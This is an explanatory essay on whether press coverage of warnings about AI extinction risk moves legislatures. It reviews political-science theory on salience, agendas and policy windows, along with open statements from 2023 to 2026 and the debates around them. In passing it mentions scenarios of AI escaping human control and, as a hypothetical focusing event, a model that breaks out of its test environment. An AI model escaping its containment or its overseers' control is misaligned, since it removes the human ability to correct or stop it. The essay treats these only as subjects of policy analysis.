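# Media coverage of AI extinction risk and legislative urgency: theory and evidence

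## What salience is and how a warning might become a law

Since 2023, AI researchers, company executives and campaigners have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life. They have signed open letters and joint statements, and some have resigned from AI companies and told reporters why. Many of them want legislatures to treat the danger as urgent, and they expect press coverage to help. For more than half a century, researchers have studied whether coverage makes legislatures treat an issue as urgent, mostly for other issues such as crime, defence and the environment.

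These warnings are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and especially superintelligence (a future AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks).

### Salience and opinion

Salience is how much attention and importance people give an issue at a given time. It differs from opinion, which is what they want done about the issue. A voter may fear AI and want the government to regulate it, but still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries.

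American polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that there are many such voters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of adults were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Two weeks later AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research group NORC, asked adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 84% named the cost of living and 35% named AI. Respondents could name several issues, so choosing the cost of living did not prevent them from also choosing AI. If both samples reflect the same public, at least half of American adults want safety standards but do not count AI among the issues most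 important to their vote.

The word "salience" came into political science from the study of voting, where it has an exact meaning. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the usual model. On each issue *j* a voter has a preferred position, *S*, and a politician has a position, *Q*. The further apart the two lie, the less the voter likes the politician, and each gap counts in proportion to a weight, *b*. In its simplest form:

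$$U = a - \sum_j b_j\,|S_j - Q_j|$$

Here *U* is how much the voter likes the politician, *a* is a constant, *S* is opinion, and *b* is salience. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a voter wants strict rules on AI and firm action on prices. On a ten-point scale, the challenger agrees with the voter exactly about AI but is 4 points away on prices. The incumbent is 8 points away on AI and only 2 on prices. If the voter puts nine tenths of the weight on prices and the rest on AI, the challenger is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points away overall and the incumbent is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6. The incumbent wins the vote despite opposing the AI rules the voter wants. If the weight on AI rises to three tenths, the challenger's total falls to 2.8, the incumbent's rises to 3.8, and the vote switches, though the voter's opinions haven't changed. The switch happens when AI has a fifth of the weight. This is why advocates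 may still want attention for their issue when polls already show a majority on their side.

Since the weights add up to 1, an issue can gain weight only if others lose it. An economic crisis or a pandemic can take immigration off voters' minds for a while, as Alexander Kustov and James Dennison note in an explainer for the political-science site Good Authority (2024). They also describe "issue publics", groups of citizens who care intensely about one subject and vote, donate and write letters accordingly. Legislators have more to fear from a small group that will change its vote over an issue than from a large majority that won't, which helps to explain why gun control fails in Congress despite majority support in American polls.

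Salience is harder to measure than to define. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien objects that this question confuses how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is. He defines a problem as a gap between what people want and what they get. Someone may care a great deal about national security but never mention it in peacetime, because nothing seems wrong. People name the issue for which importance multiplied by the size of the gap is largest, so their answer can change just because inflation fell or a war ended, even if every issue matters to them as much as before. In Gallup's figures from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators worsened, and mentions of foreign affairs rose when Americans' dislike of Russia grew.

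Changing the question's wording from most important "problem" to most important "issue" does not fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers to the two versions and found them very similar. Both mostly tracked how bad things seemed. So if fewer people name AI in next year's polls, they may be just as concerned about AI as before but more worried about a recession.

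### Agendas and frames

Researchers distinguish three agendas. The media agenda is the issues that news outlets cover, the public agenda is the issues that citizens are thinking about, and the policy agenda is the issues that officials work on. Agenda-setting is the process by which attention to an issue on one agenda raises attention to it on another.

The founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, compared the first two. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and sorted the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that served the town. The emphasis the news gave to the main campaign issues closely matched the emphasis voters gave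 them, with a correlation of 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. The tables list only five main issues, however, which makes the correlation weaker evidence than it looks, and McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote that it did not prove agenda-setting. They took their hypothesis from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

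What people think about an issue depends partly on framing, or which causes, harms or remedies its presentation emphasizes. In the late 1990s, American newspapers began to focus their death penalty coverage on innocent people on death row, and Baumgartner and two co-authors concluded that this shift contributed to a decline in death sentences. Framing matters for AI because people can pay attention to AI without thinking about extinction. A story about lost jobs suggests help for workers, and a story about Chinese competition suggests subsidies for American laboratories. Either could move AI up the policy agenda and lead to a law that is unrelated to extinction risk.

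The political scientist Peter van Aelst argues in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, a review of the research, that there is no single policy agenda either. Speeches, parliamentary questions, statutes and budget lines all show official attention, but their consequences differ greatly. He places them on a scale from symbolic, where politicians talk, to substantial, where the law or spending changes.

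### The stages of a bill

In the US Congress, a bill begins when a member of the House or the Senate introduces it. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills go no further. The bill goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify and members question them. If the chair wants to proceed, the committee amends the bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Party leaders then decide whether to schedule a floor vote. In the Senate, most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 members just to end debate. The bill becomes law if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

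Attention could matter at any of these points, though not equally. Heavy coverage gives a member a reason to put their name on a bill and a chair a reason to hold a hearing, and both can claim credit the same week. A committee or floor vote needs a majority and takes time that leaders could use for something else. Coverage can make a "no" vote harder to defend, but it can also prompt opponents to act. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) cites an earlier model of Wolfe's in which heavy coverage lengthened the time between a bill's introduction and its passage but had no direct effect on whether it passed. Van Aelst attributes this kind of delay to news about conflict, which mobilises opponents and makes compromise harder.

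### The chain of claims

Seeking coverage in order to get a law rests on five claims:

1. A warning wins news coverage.
2. Coverage raises public concern, or lawmakers' belief that the public is concerned.
3. Lawmakers give the issue time.
4. They pass a law.
5. The law reduces the risk.

The alternative in the second claim means that news could move a legislator without moving a single voter. Politicians often have no poll on the question at hand, so they treat the news as a stand-in for public opinion. They also tend to believe that the news sways the public, and they act on that belief whether or not it is true. Van Aelst describes a study of members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in which the influence that politicians attributed to the media affected both their efforts to appear in the news and their work in parliament. Politicians also follow the news to learn what their colleagues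 and rivals are planning, and to pick out what matters from more information than they can absorb. But an advocate who relies on lawmakers' beliefs about the public takes a risk, because the effect may vanish when a lawmaker sees a poll in which AI ranks far below prices as a public concern.

Evidence for one claim in the chain does not establish the next. A poll that finds more worry about AI after an open letter supports the claim that coverage raises concern, but doesn't show whether any committee will hold a hearing. Wolfe and colleagues complain that much communication research has repeatedly shown that news affects the public but has seldom checked whether policy changed. Where researchers have checked, the effect is weaker for more consequential political actions. In a review by van Aelst and Stefaan Walgrave, every study that found a strong media effect had measured words, such as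 parliamentary debates or presidential speeches. Studies of legislation and actual policy found much smaller effects. Studies of budgets found hardly any effect, which is unsurprising because budgets change little from year to year regardless of news coverage. A count of speeches or hearings about AI is therefore weak evidence that a law will follow.

This research does not cover the last step, from law to lower risk, so evidence that attention produces laws does not show that those laws make anyone safer. A statute might require AI companies to publish safety plans without changing their conduct. It might also be a policy overreaction, a government response that imposes greater burdens than the problem justifies.

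Uncertainty builds up quickly along the chain. If each of the five steps had, hypothetically, an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen about 33% of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If each had a 50% chance, it would happen about 3% of the time. But a warning can also skip steps. Lawmakers may hear the same experts in a private briefing and write a bill while the public is thinking about something else. In that case, a weak link between coverage and public concern would not prevent a law, and the passage of a law would not show that coverage contributed to it.

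### Reverse causation and common causes

Most of the evidence on these steps is that news stories about AI and bills about AI increase together. This may reflect reverse causation, with politicians driving the news, because officials are journalists' main sources for stories about policy. Suppose a senator's staff brief reporters on her planned AI bill in March, the stories run in April, and she introduces the bill in May. Anyone who counts stories and bills will see coverage rise a month before the bill and may conclude that the press prompted it. Researchers often use timing to work out which of two things caused the other, but in this case the timing would mislead them.

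This is common enough that political scientists have modeled it. Van Aelst describes a study of Congress that follows a cycle in which politicians create a message, promote it, win coverage and then respond to that coverage. Studies that test for influence in both directions generally find that politicians and the media influence each other, but they disagree about which influence is stronger. Interviews are no more reliable as evidence of the media's influence. When the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed Washington policymakers for his 1984 book, they gave the press little credit for shaping their priorities. Wolfe and colleagues suggest this was because the people he interviewed were as likely to be the source of a news story as its target.

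The other trap is a common cause, something that drives both the news and the politics. If an AI system shut down a hospital network, reporters would cover it and a committee would hold a hearing, and each might well do so without the other. A campaign can also be a common cause, since an organisation that places a story about extinction in a newspaper may be lobbying committee staff in the same week. If a hearing follows, the lobbying alone may have caused it.

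In 1972, McCombs and Shaw faced the objection that voters and journalists might simply be reacting to the same events. They replied that voters learn about national politics almost entirely through the news. This is a good reply for voters, and it would also hold for AI, since few people have direct experience of frontier models behaving dangerously. It fails for legislators, who can also learn about events from staff, lobbyists, expert witnesses and classified briefings.

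Crime policy in the United States shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. Violent crime began to rise quickly in the late 1960s, and news coverage, public concern and congressional attention rose with it. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the coverage caused neither the crime wave nor the shift in the policy agenda, because the crime was real and everyone was responding to it. During the 1970s the public turned to economic worries, while the press and Congress stayed focused on crime. Federal spending on crime began a long climb in the mid-1980s. The cycle of coverage, concern and policymaking continued after the crime rate had stopped rising, and news coverage had become part of what sustained it.

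Measuring the effect of AI coverage means estimating how much more lawmakers did than they would have done after the same events and lobbying with less coverage. Comparing months of heavy and light coverage cannot isolate this effect, because coverage is heavier when something has happened, and the event itself may have prompted lawmakers to act. Isolating it requires coverage that varied for a reason unrelated to AI or to Congress's plans, as when researchers assign news stories at random or an unrelated disaster fills the front pages on the day of a warning.

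## How advocates seek coverage of AI extinction risk

Advocates have the most control over the first of the five claims in the chain, that a warning gets news coverage. Their best-known tool is the open letter or joint statement, a short text signed by many people.

### Five statements

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in March, within weeks of the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May. The one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority" and proposes no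 policy.

In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), stressed that the ban would not affect ordinary AI development.

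The fourth statement, Pacing the Frontier, came from employees of the AI companies in July 2026. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, in case the need arose. They did not yet ask any company to slow down.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself while warning about it.

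| Statement | Request | Addressed to | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause in training above GPT-4 | AI laboratories, then governments | 31,810, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Priority for extinction risk | Nobody in particular | Scientists and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
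| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Conditional ban | Nobody in particular | 134,015 by August 2026, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for a possible slowdown | US government | 1,224 AI company employees, including Anthropic's chief executive |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Rejection of Anthropic's "attempt to amass power" | Investors, employees and the public | More than 1,000 within a week, including Steven Pinker and Judea Pearl |

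### How the statements were meant to work

The Center for AI Safety wrote its one-sentence statement on AI risk partly to create "common knowledge" that many experts take the worst risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose half the members of a congressional committee privately fear extinction from AI, but none will raise it because each expects the others to laugh. When the heads of three AI companies voice the same fear on the front page, each member knows that the others have seen it too. Separate private briefings could not do this, because no member would know what the others had heard.

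This purpose explains why the statement was so short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a longer text can bury its message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He hoped others would then think about policies.

Signatures also lend authority. The employees' letter drew on inside knowledge, and its signatories work for the companies that a slowdown would constrain. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement among bitter rivals was itself a warning. Only a minority of staff signed the letter, though more may have agreed with it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reproduces a count from the day of release, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, which found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of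 Google DeepMind's. Senior people were more likely to sign than these averages suggest, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

Advocates can also make news by gathering people who normally oppose each other. The Statement on Superintelligence paired Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, with Rice, who was national security adviser to Barack Obama. A legislator who sees both names can expect some political cover from either party. The coalition against Anthropic was even more unusual. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, found safety researchers on the list beside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. People who disagree that much can agree to oppose a company more easily than they can agree on a law, and the text doesn't propose one.

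Some advocates also hope to widen the Overton window, the range of proposals that politicians can support in public without being dismissed. If Nobel laureates and well-known conservatives ask for a ban on superintelligence, a senator who wants only safety tests may look moderate. Alongside the statement, FLI released a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed with it and 5% preferred the status quo. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety argued that the signatures and the poll together countered the long-standing criticism that worries about superintelligence lack scientific and public support.

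In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), a critic of the warnings, notes that American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, the president of the European Commission was repeating the one-sentence statement almost word for word. This is some evidence that politicians could respectably worry about more risks than before, though not necessarily propose more to address them.

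The pause letter and the employees' letter both address a collective problem. Each company fears that if it slows down alone, a less careful rival will overtake it, so even a company that wants to slow down keeps going. FLI thought a public commitment by all the laboratories would relieve this pressure, but no laboratory paused in 2023. The employees asked for outside help, because companies that distrust each other need someone neutral to check that everyone has slowed down.

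The statement against Anthropic was meant to put pressure on the company through its reputation. The center published it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors and reporters were already paying attention. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the offering went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. Any effect on recruitment or lawmakers would take longer to appear.

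### Whether the pause letter's demand backfired

Mowshowitz refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it was deeply flawed, but at the time he was glad it existed. He now calls that a mistake. He argues that the letter weakened the Center for AI Safety's better statement, and that opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted a pause in 2023.

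FLI gave a more positive account in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published within days of the letter. It reported "intense media coverage" and said the proposed pause could help channel political will. As evidence, it cited UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which had used the letter to press governments to act on UNESCO's AI ethics principles. It also noted that another nonprofit had asked the US Federal Trade Commission that week to stop new GPT releases, though that request was probably already in preparation before the letter came out.

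The letter's precise demand did put off some potential signatories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". FLI later had to explain how to tell whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4", and suggested using the amount of computation in its training. The letter was also damaged for reasons unrelated to the demand, because someone shared it online before its planned release and people added false signatures.

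But two months later Altman and several other leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed the one-sentence statement, so whatever they disliked about the letter did not stop them from publicly addressing the subject. Mowshowitz's complaint about mockery is harder to assess, because it rests on his own experience of the debate and nobody can observe how the statement would have fared without the letter.

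Vaguer demands have also met resistance. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the Statement on Superintelligence counterproductive because it did not say how a ban would work. He argued that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible, and that global coordination would create an organisation with essentially unchecked power, which could be worse. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although the text concerns only superintelligence.

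The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can establish that they share a goal before they work out a plan. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour" in law. Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to enforce, and said he would have kept quiet if the statement had just said never to build superintelligence. He objected to the condition about proving it safe because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the drafters included the condition to win over people like Ball.

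By July 2026 Ball worked at OpenAI. Although he was a prominent opponent of a ban, he signed the employees' letter, which asked for preparation for a possible slowdown. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

The employees' letter did so by leaving a great deal out, including any mention of extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence, complained that a reader may take the phrase "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies' computers, while a signatory may mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and thinks it was worth the extra signatures. The ambiguity also carries a risk for advocates who want a law, because Congress could satisfy the letter by funding research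 on verification without limiting any company.

### Books, scenarios, scorecards and money

Advocates made the case in books long before they made it in letters. Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He finds it odd that the debate of autumn 2026 began with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a junior Anthropic researcher whose claims were not new, rather than with either book. News outlets need an event to report, and a resignation gives them one even when the argument behind it is old.

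Scenarios turn the argument into a story with dates. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, an account of how AI that automates its own development could escape human control. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the Center for AI Safety covered in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (2026). A supplement includes Kokotajlo's own estimates of how likely the world is to follow each of several plans. After the employees' letter, he publicly revised them to be more optimistic.

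Scorecards give reporters a ranking, and advocates can issue a new one whenever companies change their conduct. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company each from the United States, China and Europe. The coverage included Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), in which Tegmark spoke of "flashing red warning lights and fire alarms". Reporters will usually ask companies that score badly for comment, and Mistral objected in the same article that the method penalises companies that release their models openly.

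Advocates also reach audiences without persuading an editor. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* has more than 23,000 subscribers. Campaign groups such as ControlAI have sponsored videos by YouTube creators. In October 2025, billboards in San Francisco advertised "Replacement AI", a satirical company that promised to make humans unnecessary. Some donors pay for reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders have included FLI, supports reporters in established newsrooms. Such grants can increase coverage of AI without giving donors control over its content, but they also give critics a reason to question its independence.

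The largest documented sums went into elections. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms. (A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on an election if it does not coordinate with a candidate.) Groups that she classes as AI safety or AI populist spent $44.4 million of this, and groups aligned with the technology industry spent $27.9 million. The $44.4 million does not measure spending on warnings about extinction, because it includes populist groups, for which data centres were a major issue.

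### How much AI news is about extinction

Despite this activity, extinction occupied a small part of AI coverage in the period researchers have measured. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o to find the articles that reported harms or risks and sort them by type. Of 16,312 such articles, 7.24% mentioned existential risk, which the researchers defined to include loss of control over AI as well as extinction. That is about 1,180 articles, or under 3% of all those collected.

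Harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles about risk. Legal harms, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, appeared in 32.9%, and environmental harm in only 1.86%.

Outlets in Europe and the Middle East mentioned existential risk in 9.0% of their articles about AI risks, compared with 6.7% in North America. The share was lowest in Africa. It varied about as much by political leaning as by region, at 9.1% for right-leaning outlets and 6.8% for left-leaning ones. It reached 23.1% among right-leaning outlets in Australia and its neighbours, but the sample included few such outlets.

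These numbers are approximate. The collection leaves out paywalled articles, including those from some of the newspapers that officials read most. It also leaves out everything in other languages, which makes the European figure especially doubtful. The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 items and judged about 15% of GPT-4o's labels plainly wrong. An article that ridicules fear of extinction would also count as mentioning extinction.

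*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second study by the same team, found that 20.0% of American articles about AI risks covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This is compatible with the first study because the category is much wider than extinction and includes, for example, a chatbot that gives bad answers. Within this category, left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about unreliable products, while right-leaning ones wrote about catastrophe and loss of control. Two outlets can therefore give AI safety similar space but leave their readers worried about different things.

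Neither study can show whether the open letters increased coverage of extinction risk, because both pool nearly three years of articles instead of comparing mentions of extinction before and after March or May 2023. Both also end before the last three of the five statements. Fear of losing control of AI was in the news before the letters. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI, cites an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage that had found this fear growing by 2017.

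### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Many critics think that the warnings help the AI companies they seem aimed at. Kayser-Bril, who works for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, compares the warnings to the tobacco industry's response to evidence of harm, which was to ask for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and to make it seem that only the companies building such powerful systems can control them. He points out that the EU was negotiating its AI Act when the pause letter appeared, and that none of the executives who signed the letter paused development.

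Meyer made a related criticism of the one-sentence statement, which he thought exaggerated the power of the technology while asking for nothing that could limit the companies' options. Philip Ball complains that reporters assume the people who build AI know best how dangerous it is, and that the industry therefore sets the terms of the debate even when its own employees criticise it.

The argument combines claims about benefits, motives and effects, each with different evidence. Companies could clearly benefit from a reputation for making something powerful. Kayser-Bril infers their motives largely from timing, and he doubts that executives ever agreed on a plan. He also attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but a nonprofit organised it. FLI's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting academics and the heads of other nonprofits, and most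 signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Researchers have studied the effects in experiments that test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

In 2023, FLI answered the charge of distraction by saying that concern about present and future harms was "not mutually exclusive" and by listing its support for the AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. In the pause letter, questions about propaganda and lost jobs come before those about loss of control. FLI answered the charge of hype by saying that leading scientists think human-level AI is achievable and that companies openly say they are trying to build it.

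Fear can also hurt a company, because frightened voters may demand restrictions. Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI saying that they needed to "sell the public" on human-level AI, or the public would not let them build it. This is one man's recollection, but it is consistent with that risk.

The signatures give the critics some support. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement that asked for no policy, but none of them is among the leading names on the call for a ban. OpenAI endorsed the 2026 letter, which would not slow anyone down by itself. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a super PAC network that, according to Gage, believes regulation protects established companies and helps China. Self-interest could explain this pattern, but so could a sincere belief that AI is dangerous and that a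 ban would be worse, which is roughly what Dean Ball argued before he joined OpenAI.

By November 2026 some advocates had adopted part of the critics' case. Nolan wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. The Center for AI Safety's coalition accused the company of using its reputation for that concern to attract investors and staff, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". In 2023 the center had counted Amodei's signature among its most prominent. A company can now cite its own warnings as proof that it is responsible, and the advocates who first publicised those warnings have to explain to reporters why they no longer trust it.

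## Theories of how public attention moves a legislature

Coverage helps advocates only if it changes what lawmakers do. Political scientists have proposed several ways this could happen and some reasons it might not. They developed their theories for issues such as pollution, crime and nuclear power, so any prediction about AI is an inference from those issues.

### Widening a conflict

People who are losing an argument often want more people to join it. Schattschneider explained this in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) with a quarrel between Tom and Dick. If Harry intervenes, he changes the quarrel no matter what he does, and so does everyone who joins after him. The stronger side therefore tries to keep a dispute small enough that everybody knows in advance who will win, while the weaker side takes it public and appeals to the government.

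A researcher who thinks an AI company is moving too fast, and has lost that argument inside the company, can resign and talk to a reporter. Doing so brings in voters and legislators, who don't work for the company. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper built a theory of business power on a similar idea, that companies win more easily when few voters are watching.

People who widen a dispute cannot choose who joins it. Some of the groups that spent money on AI in the 2026 midterms cared mainly about data centres, and a law on electricity prices might satisfy them. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", because whoever decides what a dispute is about strongly influences who wins. If Congress debates how to build superintelligence before China does, advocates of a pause start at a disadvantage, even if many members attend the debate.

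Schattschneider thought that a bigger, unrelated conflict threatens a cause more than its opponents do, because it takes the public's attention. A war or a recession could draw attention away from AI in this way. His account implies that a warning about AI will bring more groups and politicians into the dispute, provided nothing larger is going on, but it doesn't predict which side will gain. He offered the account as a way of looking at politics and said nobody could prove it.

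### The issue-attention cycle

Even without a war or a recession, the public may lose interest. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, wrote after a surge of American concern about the environment and asked how long it would last. He argued that public interest in a domestic problem changes much faster than the problem itself, and usually goes through five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The problem is already serious, and some experts may be alarmed, but most people are not paying attention.
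2. **Alarmed discovery.** People suddenly notice the problem, often because of dramatic events, and feel confident that the government can soon solve it.
3. **Realising the cost.** They learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often because the cause of the problem also benefits millions of people.
4. **Decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others get bored. A newer problem takes its place.
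5. **Post-problem.** Interest returns only occasionally, but the agencies and programmes that the government created at the peak usually survive.

Cars are Downs's example of the third stage. They cause smog and traffic, but the people who complain about smog also drive. A law that slowed frontier AI would similarly hurt investors and people who use AI at work. The fourth stage is easy to imagine too, since someone who fears extinction and feels unable to prevent it has a good reason to stop thinking about it.

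AI extinction risk does not fit the cycle perfectly. Downs thought the cycle applied mostly to problems that hurt a minority, because most people don't suffer enough from them to stay interested. Extinction would hurt everyone, but nobody is suffering from it yet, so the risk may hold attention just as poorly. He also thought that conditions were usually worst before the public noticed them. People who warn about AI expect the danger to grow as models improve. If they are right, new incidents could set off alarmed discovery several times.

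Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) looked for the cycle in the structure of the US government. They recorded 2,071 changes to federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. Two thirds of the changes in environmental organisations, for example, came after 1970. In the areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. The peaks came when public concern was highest or soon after.

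This supports Downs's claim that a burst of attention has lasting effects, but the measure is crude. The peak for defence was the Second World War, which was more than a passing public enthusiasm, and an agency can survive without much money or power. If the pattern holds for AI, advocates would gain most from using a peak in attention to create a permanent office with staff and legal duties.

### Policy windows

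Many surges of attention produce no law. John Kingdon explained this by distinguishing three largely independent "streams" of activity. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of government and the national mood.

A policy window is a short period in which a law becomes possible because a problem has attention, a solution is available and policymakers are willing to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the solution has to be ready beforehand, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design one.

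The Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* includes a summary of Kingdon's book that lists several reasons why policy windows close: the crisis passes, an important official leaves, people come to believe the problem has been fixed, or no single proposal wins out. The last is a particular danger for AI legislation, because a senator who found all the public statements since 2023 convincing would still not know which bill to support. On Kingdon's theory, a statement that proposes no policy, like the Center for AI Safety's in 2023, is little weakened by the omission if somebody else has a bill ready, but the attention it attracts may be wasted if nobody does.

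A focusing event, a sudden and striking event that draws attention to a problem, can help open a policy window. Wolfe and colleagues give the example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Environmental and fishing groups used the coverage to promote their own account of the problem and their own remedies, and oil pollution laws later changed. Human extinction cannot serve as a focusing event, because nobody would be left to legislate. Advocates have to use smaller events, such as a resignation or a model that breaks out of a test environment, and persuade lawmakers that these are early signs of something much worse.

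Kingdon's theory is easy to apply after the fact, since anyone can say that a window was open if a law passed and closed if it didn't. The theory is more useful if observers specify in advance what an open window would look like. For AI, the signs might be a finished bill with sponsors in both parties and a committee chair willing to schedule a vote. The theory then predicts that the same amount of coverage will lead to a law when those conditions hold and to little more than discussion when they don't.

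### Long stability and sudden change

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for a book they published two years later, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) asked how powerful industries lose. They studied eight issues over the twentieth century. In 1955, Americans believed that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they thought it was dangerous. Opinion on pesticides and tobacco reversed in a similar way.

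Baumgartner and Jones start from the fact that Congress can deal with only a few major subjects at a time. It leaves the others to small communities of specialists, typically some committee members, agency officials and companies. These communities can handle thousands of issues at once, mostly through minor adjustments. Baumgartner and Jones call a community dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly.

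A monopoly over policy lasts as long as outsiders accept a favourable image of what it does. The nuclear industry was associated with economic progress and technical expertise. When critics replaced that image with one of danger, politicians who had stayed out of nuclear policy felt entitled to intervene. Each intervention can attract more coverage, which attracts more politicians. This is known as positive feedback. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compare it to dropping grains of sand on a pile, where most landslides are small but a few are huge, even without a large cause.

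Baumgartner and colleagues cite the surge of attention to crime in the late 1960s as an example of sudden change. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. They acknowledge that nobody can say whether the press, the public or Congress was the main cause, so the case doesn't show whether the press can start such a change.

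For AI, their theory implies long periods in which warnings seem to achieve nothing, followed by a large change that nobody could have predicted from the number of news stories. Advocates would need to change AI's image from a source of growth to a source of danger. If Congress refused to act, they could also turn to the many other venues in the United States where officials can make binding decisions, such as courts and state legislatures.

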